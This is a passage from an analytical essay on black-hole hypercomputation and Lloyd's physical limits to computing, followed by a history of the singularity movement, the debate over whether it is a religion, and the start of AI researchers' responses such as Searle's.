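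The rotation is essential. Without it, a is zero and the formula puts the inner horizon at r = 0, where the singularity is. Everything that falls into a non-rotating hole ends there, and signals sent late enough never reach the observer. In a rotating hole the singularity is a ring, which she can miss.

Etesi and Németi also chose their travellers' paths to avoid a problem with an earlier proposal by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whose observer had to accelerate without limit. Both travellers move freely under gravity and feel no acceleration. Tidal forces, which stretch a falling body, are also manageable if the black hole is large. Etesi and Németi cite a calculation by the physicist Amos Ori for a hole of ten million solar masses that was disturbed a million years ago, in which an object crossing the inner horizon would change its length by at most one part in 10⁵⁵.

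### What such machines could decide

Goldbach's conjecture is about every number, and a computer can check it for each one in a finite time. Other conjectures are harder to test. According to the twin prime conjecture, for every number n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. If the conjecture fails for some n, a computer looking for that pair will search forever.

Hogarth solved this by linking infinitely many Malament-Hogarth regions in a string. The first region handles n = 0. If its computer finds a pair of primes, it starts the second region on n = 1, and so on. If any region's search fails, the observer at the end receives a signal. A string of these strings can handle claims with another layer of "for every" and "there is", and each further layer needs another level of regions. A spacetime with every finite level could decide any statement of arithmetic. But it would contain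 infinitely many computers, and Welch points out that finite beings could not set them all up in a finite time.

A rotating black hole provides only one such region. Welch proved that it can decide only questions that a machine could answer by trial and error, giving an answer and changing it finitely many times before settling on the right one. The computer would signal each change, and the observer would accept the latest answer when she reached p. If the maximum number of signals is fixed in advance, even some of these questions cannot be decided. A rotating black hole could therefore test Goldbach's conjecture, but it could not decide every question of the twin-prime type.

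Welch also showed that stranger spacetimes could go beyond arithmetic, but that each spacetime has a limit. Each level of complexity needs its own separate region. Under standard assumptions, a spacetime has room for only countably many non-overlapping regions, but there are uncountably many levels. He suspects that the limit for our universe is zero.

### The obstacles and the replies

The signals are the most immediate danger to the observer. If the computer carried a lamp that shone forever at a constant frequency, it would send out infinitely many waves. All of them would reach her in a finite time, so the frequency she measures would have to rise without limit. The energy of light rises with its frequency, so the lamp would destroy her. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer sends at most a short coded message, which carries a finite amount of energy. But stars and galaxies also shine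 into the hole. Wüthrich argues that the observer survives only if this light fades fast enough over time. Ori and Lior Burko calculated that its effects on her would be finite, although Etesi and Németi accept that the question needs more work.

Even a harmless message may be unreadable. The later the computer sends it, the more the hole compresses it, so the observer needs a receiver that can detect arbitrarily short pulses. General relativity allows that, but quantum theory probably doesn't, because durations below the Planck time, roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds, may have no physical meaning. Németi and Gyula Dávid later suggested sending the computer away from the hole on a spacecraft, so its motion would stretch the signals and cancel the compression. Wüthrich notes that this could take unlimited energy. Németi and Dávid also suggested that a messenger could follow the observer into the hole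 with the result. But if nobody arrives, she can't tell whether there is no messenger or the messenger is late.

She also needs to know when she has passed p, because she can't conclude anything from silence before then. Nothing in her immediate surroundings marks the inner horizon, whose position depends on the structure of the whole spacetime. The sky would go dark as she crossed it, but only after the last of the incoming light had become extremely energetic. Wüthrich considers this the most serious obstacle apart from communication.

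The philosopher John Earman worried that something other than the computer, such as a singularity, might send the observer a false signal, because what happens at p does not follow from any complete set of facts about an earlier time. Etesi and Németi have a good answer. She can use the arrival time to work out which number the computer was checking when it sent the signal, and then check that number herself. This protects her only from false alarms. If a genuine signal is lost, she will wrongly conclude that the conjecture is true, and no finite check will reveal the mistake.

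The computer also needs unlimited memory and energy. With a fixed memory, it would eventually have to stop or repeat itself, like the machines in Tipler's theory, and it could check only finitely many even numbers. The orbit can't last forever either. If Hawking was right that black holes evaporate, one of ten million solar masses would last about 10⁸⁸ years. A computer that checked a billion even numbers a second throughout would get through about 10¹⁰⁵ of them, and receiving no signal from it would not settle the rest. Németi and Dávid proposed feeding the black hole matter to keep it from evaporating, but the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually carry any new matter out of reach.

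Etesi and Németi reply by distinguishing what an idealised device could compute under a given physical theory from what a device could compute in our universe. They defend only the first kind of hypercomputation, under general relativity. They add that most functions an ordinary Turing machine can compute are also beyond any machine in our universe, because the calculations would take too long. This is a fair defence of their theorem, but it means the theorem does not imply that anyone could ever build the machine, and they concede that quantum effects may prevent the machine from working.

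### Cosmic censorship

Earman and the philosopher John Norton examined whether Malament-Hogarth spacetimes are physically possible. In Welch's summary of their objections, the toy example need not obey any of the usual conditions on matter and energy, and another example contains loops in time. Black holes avoid these faults, but Hogarth proved that no Malament-Hogarth spacetime is "globally hyperbolic", which means that a complete description of the universe at one moment never determines everything that happens later.

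Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship conjecture holds that this cannot happen in nature. *A proof of the Geroch–Horowitz–Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (Etesi, 2018) explains its two main versions. In the weak version, black hole horizons hide singularities from the outside universe. This does not rule out the rotating-hole computer, because the observer goes inside. In the strong version, every physically reasonable spacetime that remains much the same after small disturbances is globally hyperbolic, which would rule out the computer.

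Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status of Physics*, writes that censorship is no longer an issue for slowly rotating black holes, but this is true only of the weak version. Etesi lists the rotating black hole among the exceptions that must be dismissed as unstable for the strong version to hold, and he cites evidence that small disturbances turn its inner horizon into a real singularity. Real black holes are always disturbed, if only by infalling light. Ori's calculations suggest that a traveller might survive this singularity because it is weak enough, so the question remains open. Etesi also suggests that strong censorship may be roughly equivalent to a physical law that no stable device can compute more than a Turing machine.

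### Lloyd's kilogram

The other claim does not depend on infinite paths. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (August 2000), Lloyd asked how much computing one kilogram of matter could do if only the laws of physics limited it. He imagined the matter as a laptop with a volume of one litre.

A bit flips when the system that stores it moves to a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the old one. Suppose the system has two energy levels, 0 and ε, and starts in an equal combination of both, so that its average energy is E = ε/2. In quantum mechanics the two parts of this combination drift out of step at a rate of ε/ħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. When they are half a cycle apart, the system has reached the opposite state. The time t that this takes is given by

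εt/ħ = π, so t = πħ/ε = πħ/(2E).

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that no system with average energy E can do it faster. A single logic gate can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. If many gates share the energy, each runs more slowly, but their rates add up to the same total. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives

2E/(πħ) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

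Today's computers fall far short of this limit because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and they use vast numbers of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd put the memory of the ultimate laptop at about 10³¹ bits. To use all of this memory, the laptop would have to turn its matter into energy and run as a plasma at a billion degrees. In the introduction to *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), Lloyd compares this to a thermonuclear explosion and remarks that "packaging issues alone" make computers unlikely to reach the limit.

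If engineers squeezed the same kilogram into a black hole, its energy would not change, so neither would the limit on its speed. Its radius would be R = 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant. Bekenstein's limit on information, which Tipler also used, then gives

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) = 4πGm²/(ħc ln 2) = 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 10 cm across | Radius 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m |
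| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | About 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time for each bit to flip | About 10⁻²⁰ s | About 10⁻³⁴ s |
| Time for light to cross | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | About 10⁻³⁵ s |

Collapsing the laptop into a black hole adds no speed overall and loses all but a tiny fraction of the memory, but it shortens the delay between parts. In the one-litre laptop, a bit could flip more than a billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so the laptop would have to work on many parts of a problem at once. In the black hole the two times are similar (equal, according to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*), so the whole machine can work on one step after another. In *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle*, Ng derived a limit for simple computers. Memory multiplied by the square of the processing frequency can't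 exceed roughly 10⁸⁶ per second squared. Black holes reach that limit, while an ordinary laptop of the time managed about 10³⁰.

*Black Hole Computers* notes that a black hole can serve as a computer only if its output can get out, and reports that most physicists now suspect that information does escape. The information would have to leave in the radiation the hole emits as it evaporates. By the standard formula, a one-kilogram hole would evaporate in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds and release as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb, while a hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years. Each of the larger hole's 10⁷⁷ bits would also be slow, flipping only about 7,000 times a second, because a hole's memory grows with the square of its mass while its total speed grows only in proportion to its mass.

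Lloyd's figure may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, and so of any computer, and puts the maximum for a one-kilogram black hole at about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. For a more realistic machine that stores bits in atomic nuclei, the limit is 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. Even these lower limits are so far above the speeds of present computers that they don't rule out Kurzweil's forecasts for the first half of this century.

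### From limits to forecasts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used Lloyd's limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute to show how much computing power could still grow. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, a kilogram at that limit would match about five trillion trillion civilisations of ten billion people each. He expected intelligence to use this capacity as it spread through the universe in his sixth epoch.

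Lloyd wrote that there was no guarantee that anyone would ever reach his limits. At the end of his paper, he calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap between the computers of the time and the ultimate laptop, and called it "highly unlikely" that the trend could continue that long. Clark (2000) quoted the end of the paper to the Extropians' mailing list a few days after it appeared. Kurzweil's curve is much steeper. If one extends his 2001 formula for the cost of computing, $1,000 buys 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ calculations per second in about 2090. That $1,000 would have to pay for at least a kilogram of matter working at the limit of physics, at a billion degrees, and for its container.

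The futurist John Smart drew the opposite conclusion, that advanced civilisations turn inwards instead of spreading across space. He set out this idea, the transcension hypothesis, in a 2012 paper in *Acta Astronautica*. Smart points to a long trend towards doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, from cells to brains to computer chips. He argues that the trend ends in something like a black hole, and that all sufficiently advanced civilisations end up there. Time runs more slowly near a black hole than far away, so the wait would be shorter for its inhabitants until their hole merged with those of other civilisations and they could pool what they had learned.

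This would explain why astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations. Kurzweil took the same silence as evidence that nobody had got there before us. Both men believed in accelerating change and reasoned from the same physical limits and lack of signals, but one predicted expansion and the other withdrawal, so we can't tell from the limits which will happen.

Both forecasts depend on inferring what a civilisation will do from what physics permits. Syropoulos (2008) takes a similar step in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* when he argues that nobody can set limits on what intelligence can achieve unless a specific physical law forbids it. But the absence of a physical law against dismantling the Moon is no reason to expect people to do it. A forecast also needs a series of workable machines between today's and the final one, each worthwhile to its builders. And it needs a reason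 to think that civilisations will keep wanting more computation, rather than stopping when they have enough or spending their resources on something else.

Smart also has to explain why a civilisation would want a black hole in particular. A civilisation that needed memory, or had many separate problems to solve, would do better to keep its matter spread out. A black hole's shorter delays help only when each step of a computation needs the result of the previous one, and a hole large enough to last would not release its results until after the stars had burned out. The hypercomputer doesn't give him the missing reason, because an observer who falls into the black hole can't bring the answer back out.

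To explain why astronomers see no other civilisations, Smart also needs the rule to hold without exceptions. If one civilisation in a thousand stayed outside and spread through its galaxy, astronomers might see it. Smart accepts this, but he expects such "developmental failures" to be extremely rare because embryos nearly always develop to the same plan. But embryos develop alike because they inherit instructions that natural selection has tested over many generations, and nobody has observed a single civilisation reach the stage he describes. Smart predicts that stray radio signals from young civilisations should reliably stop as they mature, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer towards the centre of the galaxy, where civilisations have had longer to disappear. Astronomers can't test the second prediction until they find inhabited planets beyond Earth.

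## The singularity movement and whether it is a religion

Vinge, Kurzweil and Smart won most of their supporters through mailing lists, conferences and popular books. Many supporters were atheists who prided themselves on following evidence. It annoyed them that outsiders kept comparing them to a congregation, though a few supporters accepted the comparison and founded churches.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

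The Extropians' mailing list was an early forum for the idea of the singularity, and its members were discussing Lloyd's limits within days of his paper. The philosopher Max More launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, he and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and its email list followed in 1991. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropians wanted to increase it. They were also transhumanists, who believe that people can use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death.

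Extropians had principles but disliked creeds. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* quotes one member's list of Extropian traits, which includes disagreeing with another Extropian about something. The member joked that the most important trait was a dogmatic opposition to dogmatism.

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, according to a glossary entry Yudkowsky posted to the list in 2001. Yudkowsky, who wanted activists rather than believers, asked Plus for the word and redefined it as someone who acts to bring a singularity about. Kurzweil later used it for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life.

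In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Extropians had complained that their list had too little discussion of what to do now, and that nobody on it had the resources to do anything. Yudkowsky approved each new member himself, looking for people with time, brains, influence or money. He thought the movement already had plenty of brains, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He ruled out most discussion of ethics, and any discussion of whether the future was desirable in principle.

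*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out four principles that defined singularitarians and five more that described most of them. A singularitarian had to want greater-than-human intelligence, work towards it, and regard the singularity as a natural event caused by technology, not by magic or moral necessity. The singularity also had to be for everyone, so a person who hoped to upload herself first and leave the rest of humanity behind would not qualify.

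The descriptive principles were more ambitious. Under "Apotheosis" (raising a human to the rank of a god), Yudkowsky hoped for endless life and growth for every person, though he accepted that this might be impossible. Under "Nonsuppression", he argued against trying to stop dangerous technologies, because a ban would leave them to terrorists and rogue states. He even suggested that humanity could share the goal of a singularity that killed everyone, if it created something better.

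In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy from earlier that year, had a target date of 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better. But within about eight months he began to doubt that a more intelligent machine would automatically be a kinder one, and he turned from building powerful AI quickly to making it safe.

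### Summits, courses and laboratories

The institute found a larger audience through the Singularity Summit, which it held every year from 2006 to 2012. Peter Thiel, who also paid for Tipler's radiation equipment, was an early backer. The organisers invited sceptics as well as supporters. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil before hundreds of people in San Jose. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, spoke at the New York summit in October 2011. He recounts in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that he had to go on early because interference from the wireless equipment had disabled another speaker's swarm of small robots.

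In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, head of the X Prize Foundation, opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with support from Google. It offered short courses on fast-moving technologies rather than degrees. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* gives the fees as $25,000 for a nine-week summer programme and $12,000 for three days of executive training. KQED's writer, a computer science student, advised readers to be wary of anyone selling them $12,000 worth of speculation about the future.

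At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the summit and the name to the university and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had written the movement's principles, which were meant to bring about the singularity, but by then he had spent a decade on the dangers of AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

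People who run AI companies also took up the word. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", and described the way AI was helping researchers build better AI as a larval form of recursive self-improvement. But he expected the change to feel gradual, because an exponential curve looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, and each new wonder soon becomes routine. This is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve than to Vinge's opaque wall, although Altman borrowed the event horizon image from Vinge's school. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, went further and posted that we had entered the singularity.

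Neither man proposed a test for this. The claim that the singularity has begun and will feel ordinary is much weaker than Vinge's in 1993, when he expected the human era to end, though the word "singularity" still makes it sound momentous.

### Who called it a rapture, a cult or a church

"The rapture of the nerds" compares uploading to the Rapture, in which many American evangelicals believe Jesus will lift true Christians up to heaven and leave everyone else to face the disasters of the last days. The usual source for the phrase is Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which has "the Rapture for nerds". The blog post *the rapture of the nerds* (2009) credits him with coining it to make fun of breathless enthusiasm for uploading, though no one seems to have established that he was first. The nerds in his novel turn out to be right, since their uploaded minds are conscious.

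People were soon using the phrase without explanation. In February 2006 a reader of a blog by Rosenbaum (2006) asked whether, if the singularity was the Rapture of the Nerds, Nerd Hell was other people. Richard Dooling called his 2008 book *Rapture for the Geeks*. The conservative commentator Wesley Smith, quoted in Vice's *How Would the World's Religions Respond to the Singularity*, described the singularity as a materialist version of the Rapture. The science fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow had already interviewed Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction* in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, where he admitted that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

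It isn't clear who first called the movement a cult, but insiders were using the word by 1996. In November of that year Yudkowsky, then 17, was drafting a letter to spread the idea of the singularity to most of the human race as soon as possible. He wanted to avoid the word "Extropian", because he was promoting the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". Another member, Damien Sullivan, replied on the Extropians' list that some of them found the strong concept of the singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general. He also wondered how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa would respond to Yudkowsky's letter. Both men were worried about how the group looked from outside. (When KQED's writer called Kurzweil's book "a cult sensation" in 2009, he only meant that it had devoted readers.)

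Horgan has made the charge most persistently. In 2008 he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that engineers should be working on the world's real problems. In 2010, after The New York Times ran a long article on Kurzweil and his admirers, he wrote in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* of the singularity "cult", noting that the term was his own, and compared the summit to a revival meeting. In response to the suggestion that clever and successful people believed in the singularity, he said he also knew clever and successful Catholics, and their faith didn't make resurrection any more credible.

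That is a fair answer to an argument from authority. But most of Horgan's case consists of ordinary scientific objections that don't depend on whether the movement is a religion. He told the 2008 summit that science had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia and didn't know how brains produce minds. He also thought Kurzweil was wrong to infer from the small size of the genome that the brain would be easy to copy, since biologists kept discovering new layers of complexity.

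Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, writes that he once found the movement funny but now finds it frightening, both because ChatGPT surprised him and because several of the world's richest men, among them Altman, Musk and Thiel, now believe in some version of the singularity and have grown close to President Trump. Drawing on the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Horgan argues that their hopes serve as an excuse for pursuing money and power, while AI damages the environment, replaces workers and fuels an arms race.

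Horgan may be right about the billionaires, but "cult" is a strange word for his complaint. A cult usually has a controlling leader and cuts its members off from outsiders. Horgan describes neither, and the movement once gave him a platform to attack it. He also overstates his scientific case by saying there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. Drugs that remove restraints on the immune system have since given some patients with advanced melanoma many more years of life.

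"Church of the Singularity" has no known author, though several writers have used similar labels. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier titled a 2010 newspaper article "The First Church of Robotics". In *Future of AI 5* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence described "the high church of Singularism", which had a day of judgement, a heaven of uploaded minds and a hell of killer robots. He complained that it distracted people from the humdrum decisions they needed to make about data. Mind Matters (2024), a site with a Christian outlook, used the label "AI church". Drawing on Blaise Pascal, its contributor argued that everyone has a God-shaped emptiness and that every religion, including the "AI cult", tries to fill it. The contributor compared the AI church's hope for the singularity to Christians' hope for the second coming of Jesus.

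Stross, an atheist, rejects the singularity partly because he sees it as a religion. In *dude you broke the future* (2018) he argued that if something looks like a religion, it probably is one. A Christian, by contrast, objects that the singularity is the wrong religion.

### The scholarly case for the comparison

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has worked out the comparison in the most detail. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books that promise immortality through uploading and the resurrection of the dead through exact copies of their personalities. His main examples are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He argues that these writers mostly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but rely on Jewish and Christian themes of salvation.

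Geraci starts from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. Their writers thought that evil controlled the world and made good people suffer. They expected God to defeat it soon, as he had always planned, and establish a new kingdom. Sinful human bodies would not be fit for this kingdom, so the saved would receive new ones. In Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil, the limits of the body take the place of evil, and technological evolution will inevitably rescue people from learning slowly, forgetting quickly and dying after a few decades.

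Critics often add that both groups believe God or technology will save a chosen few. Horgan made this comparison in 2008 when he described the Rapture as leaving "us sinners behind".

| Parallel | Apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imminent end | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon surpass people | The dates come from trends in computing |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, then virtual ones | Kurzweil also expects people to add to the bodies they have |
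| Immortality | Eternal life in God's kingdom | Uploaded minds that can be copied | Somebody has to keep the computers running |
| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Computers recreate the dead | The computers need enough information about them |
| A transformed universe | A kingdom free of evil | Matter everywhere becomes intelligent | There is no judgement of good and evil |
| An elect | God saves the righteous | Critics say the believers | Yudkowsky's principles require it to be for everyone |

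The movement most closely resembles a religion in its views on death. Moravec considered the loss of knowledge the worst thing about dying, and Kurzweil intends to bring back his father. The parallel is weakest for the idea of an elect. Yudkowsky chose the members of his mailing list carefully, but he was recruiting workers, and he expected the results of their work to reach everyone. Worley, who edited the movement's list of frequently asked questions, even advised frightened readers to work on safe technologies so that they could keep living much as they already did while others moved on.

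Geraci says that the books matter, whether or not they are plausible, because they affect how the public, companies and governments think about robotics. He wants people to debate the books' religious content openly and isn't trying to show that their predictions are false. He also notes exceptions to the pattern, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains instead of abandoning their bodies.

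Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, natural and manufactured things can hold sacred power, so a robot can have a place in this world and nobody needs to escape it. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture. If Geraci is right, people with different religious backgrounds look at the same machines and imagine different futures, which makes it more likely that culture explains why Western authors dwell on leaving the body behind. The comparison has no bearing on how fast computers improve, which is the same in Japan as in the West.

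In *Virtual Immortality* (2004 in German, 2021 in English), the German scholar Oliver Krüger traces the hopes of Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler through Teilhard's theology, Enlightenment ideas of progress and theories of evolution. He sees many religious parallels but doesn't call the movement a religion. He also considers its business side and describes the future as an inexhaustible and "very profitable resource", a description that fits the fees Singularity University charges.

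The sociologist James Hughes, who supports transhumanism, argues in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that people have always wanted to transform their lives and bodies. Before the Enlightenment they could express this desire only through religion, magic and spiritual practices, but afterwards they could also pursue it through science. In his view, singularitarians and Christians resemble each other partly because they share this nearly universal desire. Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares singularitarian writing with popular evangelical books, such as those of Hal Lindsey, who told millions of readers in the 1970s that the last days would come within a generation.

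The anthropologist Beth Singler takes her example from LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. If so, reading the argument would put the reader at risk. Some readers were upset, and Yudkowsky deleted the post. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* Singler compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. She finds it striking that the forum's members, who want to perfect human rationality and look down on religion, came up with their own version of hell. But most members, including Yudkowsky, thought the argument was wrong. Singler's example shows that atheists can find a religious idea gripping, but it doesn't show that they have a religion.

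### Groups that took the religious label

Some enthusiasts were happy to call themselves religious. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who had worked at CERN and the European Space Agency, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers and then the Turing Church. Like Tipler, he hopes that future science will resurrect the dead. Vice's *The Turing Church Preaches the Religion of the Future* describes the Turing Church as a literal faith in the future, though Prisco prefers "unreligion", meaning the benefits of religion without its drawbacks. In *technological singularity as religious* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, the president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, called the Turing Church basically a discussion group.

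Mormons already believe that human beings can become like God, and members of Cannon's association think technology may be one of the means, so the association doesn't offer a substitute for Mormonism. Cannon expects the religious view of the singularity to prevail over the secular one because it motivates people more. He may well be right about the motivation, but the religious view could still be wrong.

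Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and then a biotechnology company, started Terasem in the early 2000s with her wife Bina. Its members hold that death is optional and that God is technological, meaning that people are building God as their technology becomes more powerful and benevolent. They store "mindfiles", collections of their memories, opinions and mannerisms, in the hope that future software will turn these into conscious copies of them. Terasem calls itself a transreligion, which people can join without leaving another faith. The Church of Perpetual Life in Florida holds services for people who hope to live indefinitely. Its officiator, Neal VanDeRee, said in The Daily Dot's *superintelligence meets religion* that he thought superintelligence was inevitable.

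The best-known example is the Way of the Future, which the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski filed the paperwork to register it as a church with the American tax authorities. Its stated purpose was to promote the worship of a godhead based on artificial intelligence. Levandowski reasoned that people would have no word but "god" for a machine a billion times smarter than the smartest human. But he never held regular services or attracted much of a congregation. He closed the church at the end of 2020, gave its money to a civil rights charity, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving the church.

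These groups are all small. They show that someone can hold singularitarian beliefs as a religion, but they are poor evidence about the far larger number of people who have read Kurzweil or work at an AI company and don't think they belong to a religion.

### Does the belief rest on faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, made a sharper accusation. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argued that singularitarians have no good reasons for their belief and therefore hold it on faith. They published the full version in 2012 with Paul Bello. A fideist is someone who believes without relying on reasons, as the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought a Christian should. The argument goes roughly like this:

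1. People can believe in a momentous, unseen event because of a rational argument, because of empirical evidence, or on faith.
2. No sound rational argument supports belief in the singularity.
3. No adequate empirical evidence supports it either.
4. So those who believe in it are fideists.

Bringsjord and his co-authors conclude that believers in the singularity are not entitled to expect it, whether or not it happens. They add that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, who all believed in God, considered fideism little better than wishful thinking, and that fideism has even less of a place in science and engineering.

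The fourth step doesn't follow. Descartes offered a proof of God's existence that most philosophers today think fails, but that doesn't make him a fideist, because he believed the proof and relied on it. Good and Solomonoff also gave arguments, and Kurzweil drew graphs. If their reasoning is bad, that doesn't make them fideists either. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection in the thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, where one remarked that Bringsjord promised to debunk the arguments for the singularity and so must have known that believers had some. To show that someone is a fideist, a critic needs evidence about how that person came to believe and whether counterarguments affect the belief.

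The second and third steps are more interesting. In 2012 a critic could fairly say that nobody had observed a machine doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues have since made measurements that could have turned out differently, and these are empirical evidence about an intelligence explosion, though they don't establish that one is coming. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that machines may come to process vastly more information than people, but deny that this would be anything fundamentally new. Good's argument doesn't require anything fundamentally new. A machine that did the work of ten thousand computer scientists would be enough for Solomonoff, even if each scientist were unremarkable.

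### What the comparison explains

A belief can have a religious history and still be true. Stross argued in 2011 that transhumanists owe a good deal to Nikolai Fedorov, a 19th-century Russian librarian and devout Christian who taught that humanity had a duty to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means. A commenter on LessWrong replied that this matters only if transhumanists have also inherited some belief of his that is independently known to be wrong. Otherwise it is guilt by association. People prayed for centuries to be saved from smallpox before vaccination protected them, but the resemblance between a vaccine and an answer to prayer was not evidence for or against the vaccine.

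Kurzweil replies that he bases his predictions on data about computing and that his critics assume progress is linear. Unlike most prophets, he does make claims that anyone can check, although giving a date isn't enough to set him apart. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, relying on prophecies in the Book of Daniel, expected Christ to return in October 1844. They could only wait for the day to come, while Kurzweil's readers can look up each year how much computing $1,000 buys and see long before 2045 whether he is behind schedule.

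Many singularitarians reject the comparison. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) wrote that the singularity was the opposite of religion because it meant having confidence in human skill instead of faith in supernatural powers. Singularitarians and religious believers do hold different beliefs, but they sometimes behave alike. Members of a Facebook group called Singularity 2045 planned to send messages about the singularity to friends and strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month, and said that greater awareness would make it come sooner.

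The comparison is most useful for explaining why the idea appeals to people and where they are likely to fool themselves. In his principles, Yudkowsky firmly insisted that the singularity was not mystical. He also wrote that 150,000 people die every day, that he was working to end every kind of suffering permanently, and that this had freed him from the guilt most people in rich countries live with. A young man can get that kind of purpose from a church, a political party or a hospital. It would make Yudkowsky strongly want the singularity to be possible, and readers should allow for that when judging how confident he sounds.

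Shermer similarly distrusts anyone who predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in their own lifetime. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, so he could hope to see his singularity only with help from the medical advances he also predicts. But Solomonoff's calculation put the infinity point around 2036, when he would have been 110, and he had no comparable plan for living that long. Wishful thinking might explain why Kurzweil trusts his curves, but it can't explain Solomonoff's date, and it doesn't show whether the curves are wrong.

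The comparison with religion also fits too many outcomes. Critics compared Yudkowsky to a believer awaiting heaven when he expected superhuman machines to save the world, and they compare him to a preacher of doom now that he expects the machines to destroy it. Critics who treat both views as signs of religion never have to count Yudkowsky's change of mind as evidence against the comparison, even though people usually say that believers are unwilling to abandon a central doctrine in response to argument.

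How believers respond when a predicted date passes would be better evidence. After October 1844, some of Miller's followers gave up, while others decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place unseen in heaven. In the early 2000s, Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that most singularitarians expected the singularity by 2030 and agreed that if it hadn't happened by then, a disaster had probably prevented it. That prediction provides a similar test for his own movement. If 2031 arrives with no singularity and no disaster, singularitarians can admit they were wrong or say, as Altman and Musk already do, that it has begun.

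## How AI researchers responded, 1999 to 2009

The critics who called the singularity a religion were mostly journalists, novelists and scholars of religion. People who worked on computers and minds were more likely to argue with Kurzweil's reasoning. They doubted that a faster computer would have a mind, that anyone knew how to write its software, or that his graphs justified the dates he predicted. Hardly any of them denied that computers would keep getting faster.

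### Searle's Chess Room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He accepted all of Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power for the sake of argument, but maintained that they had no bearing on whether the machines would be conscious or understand anything.

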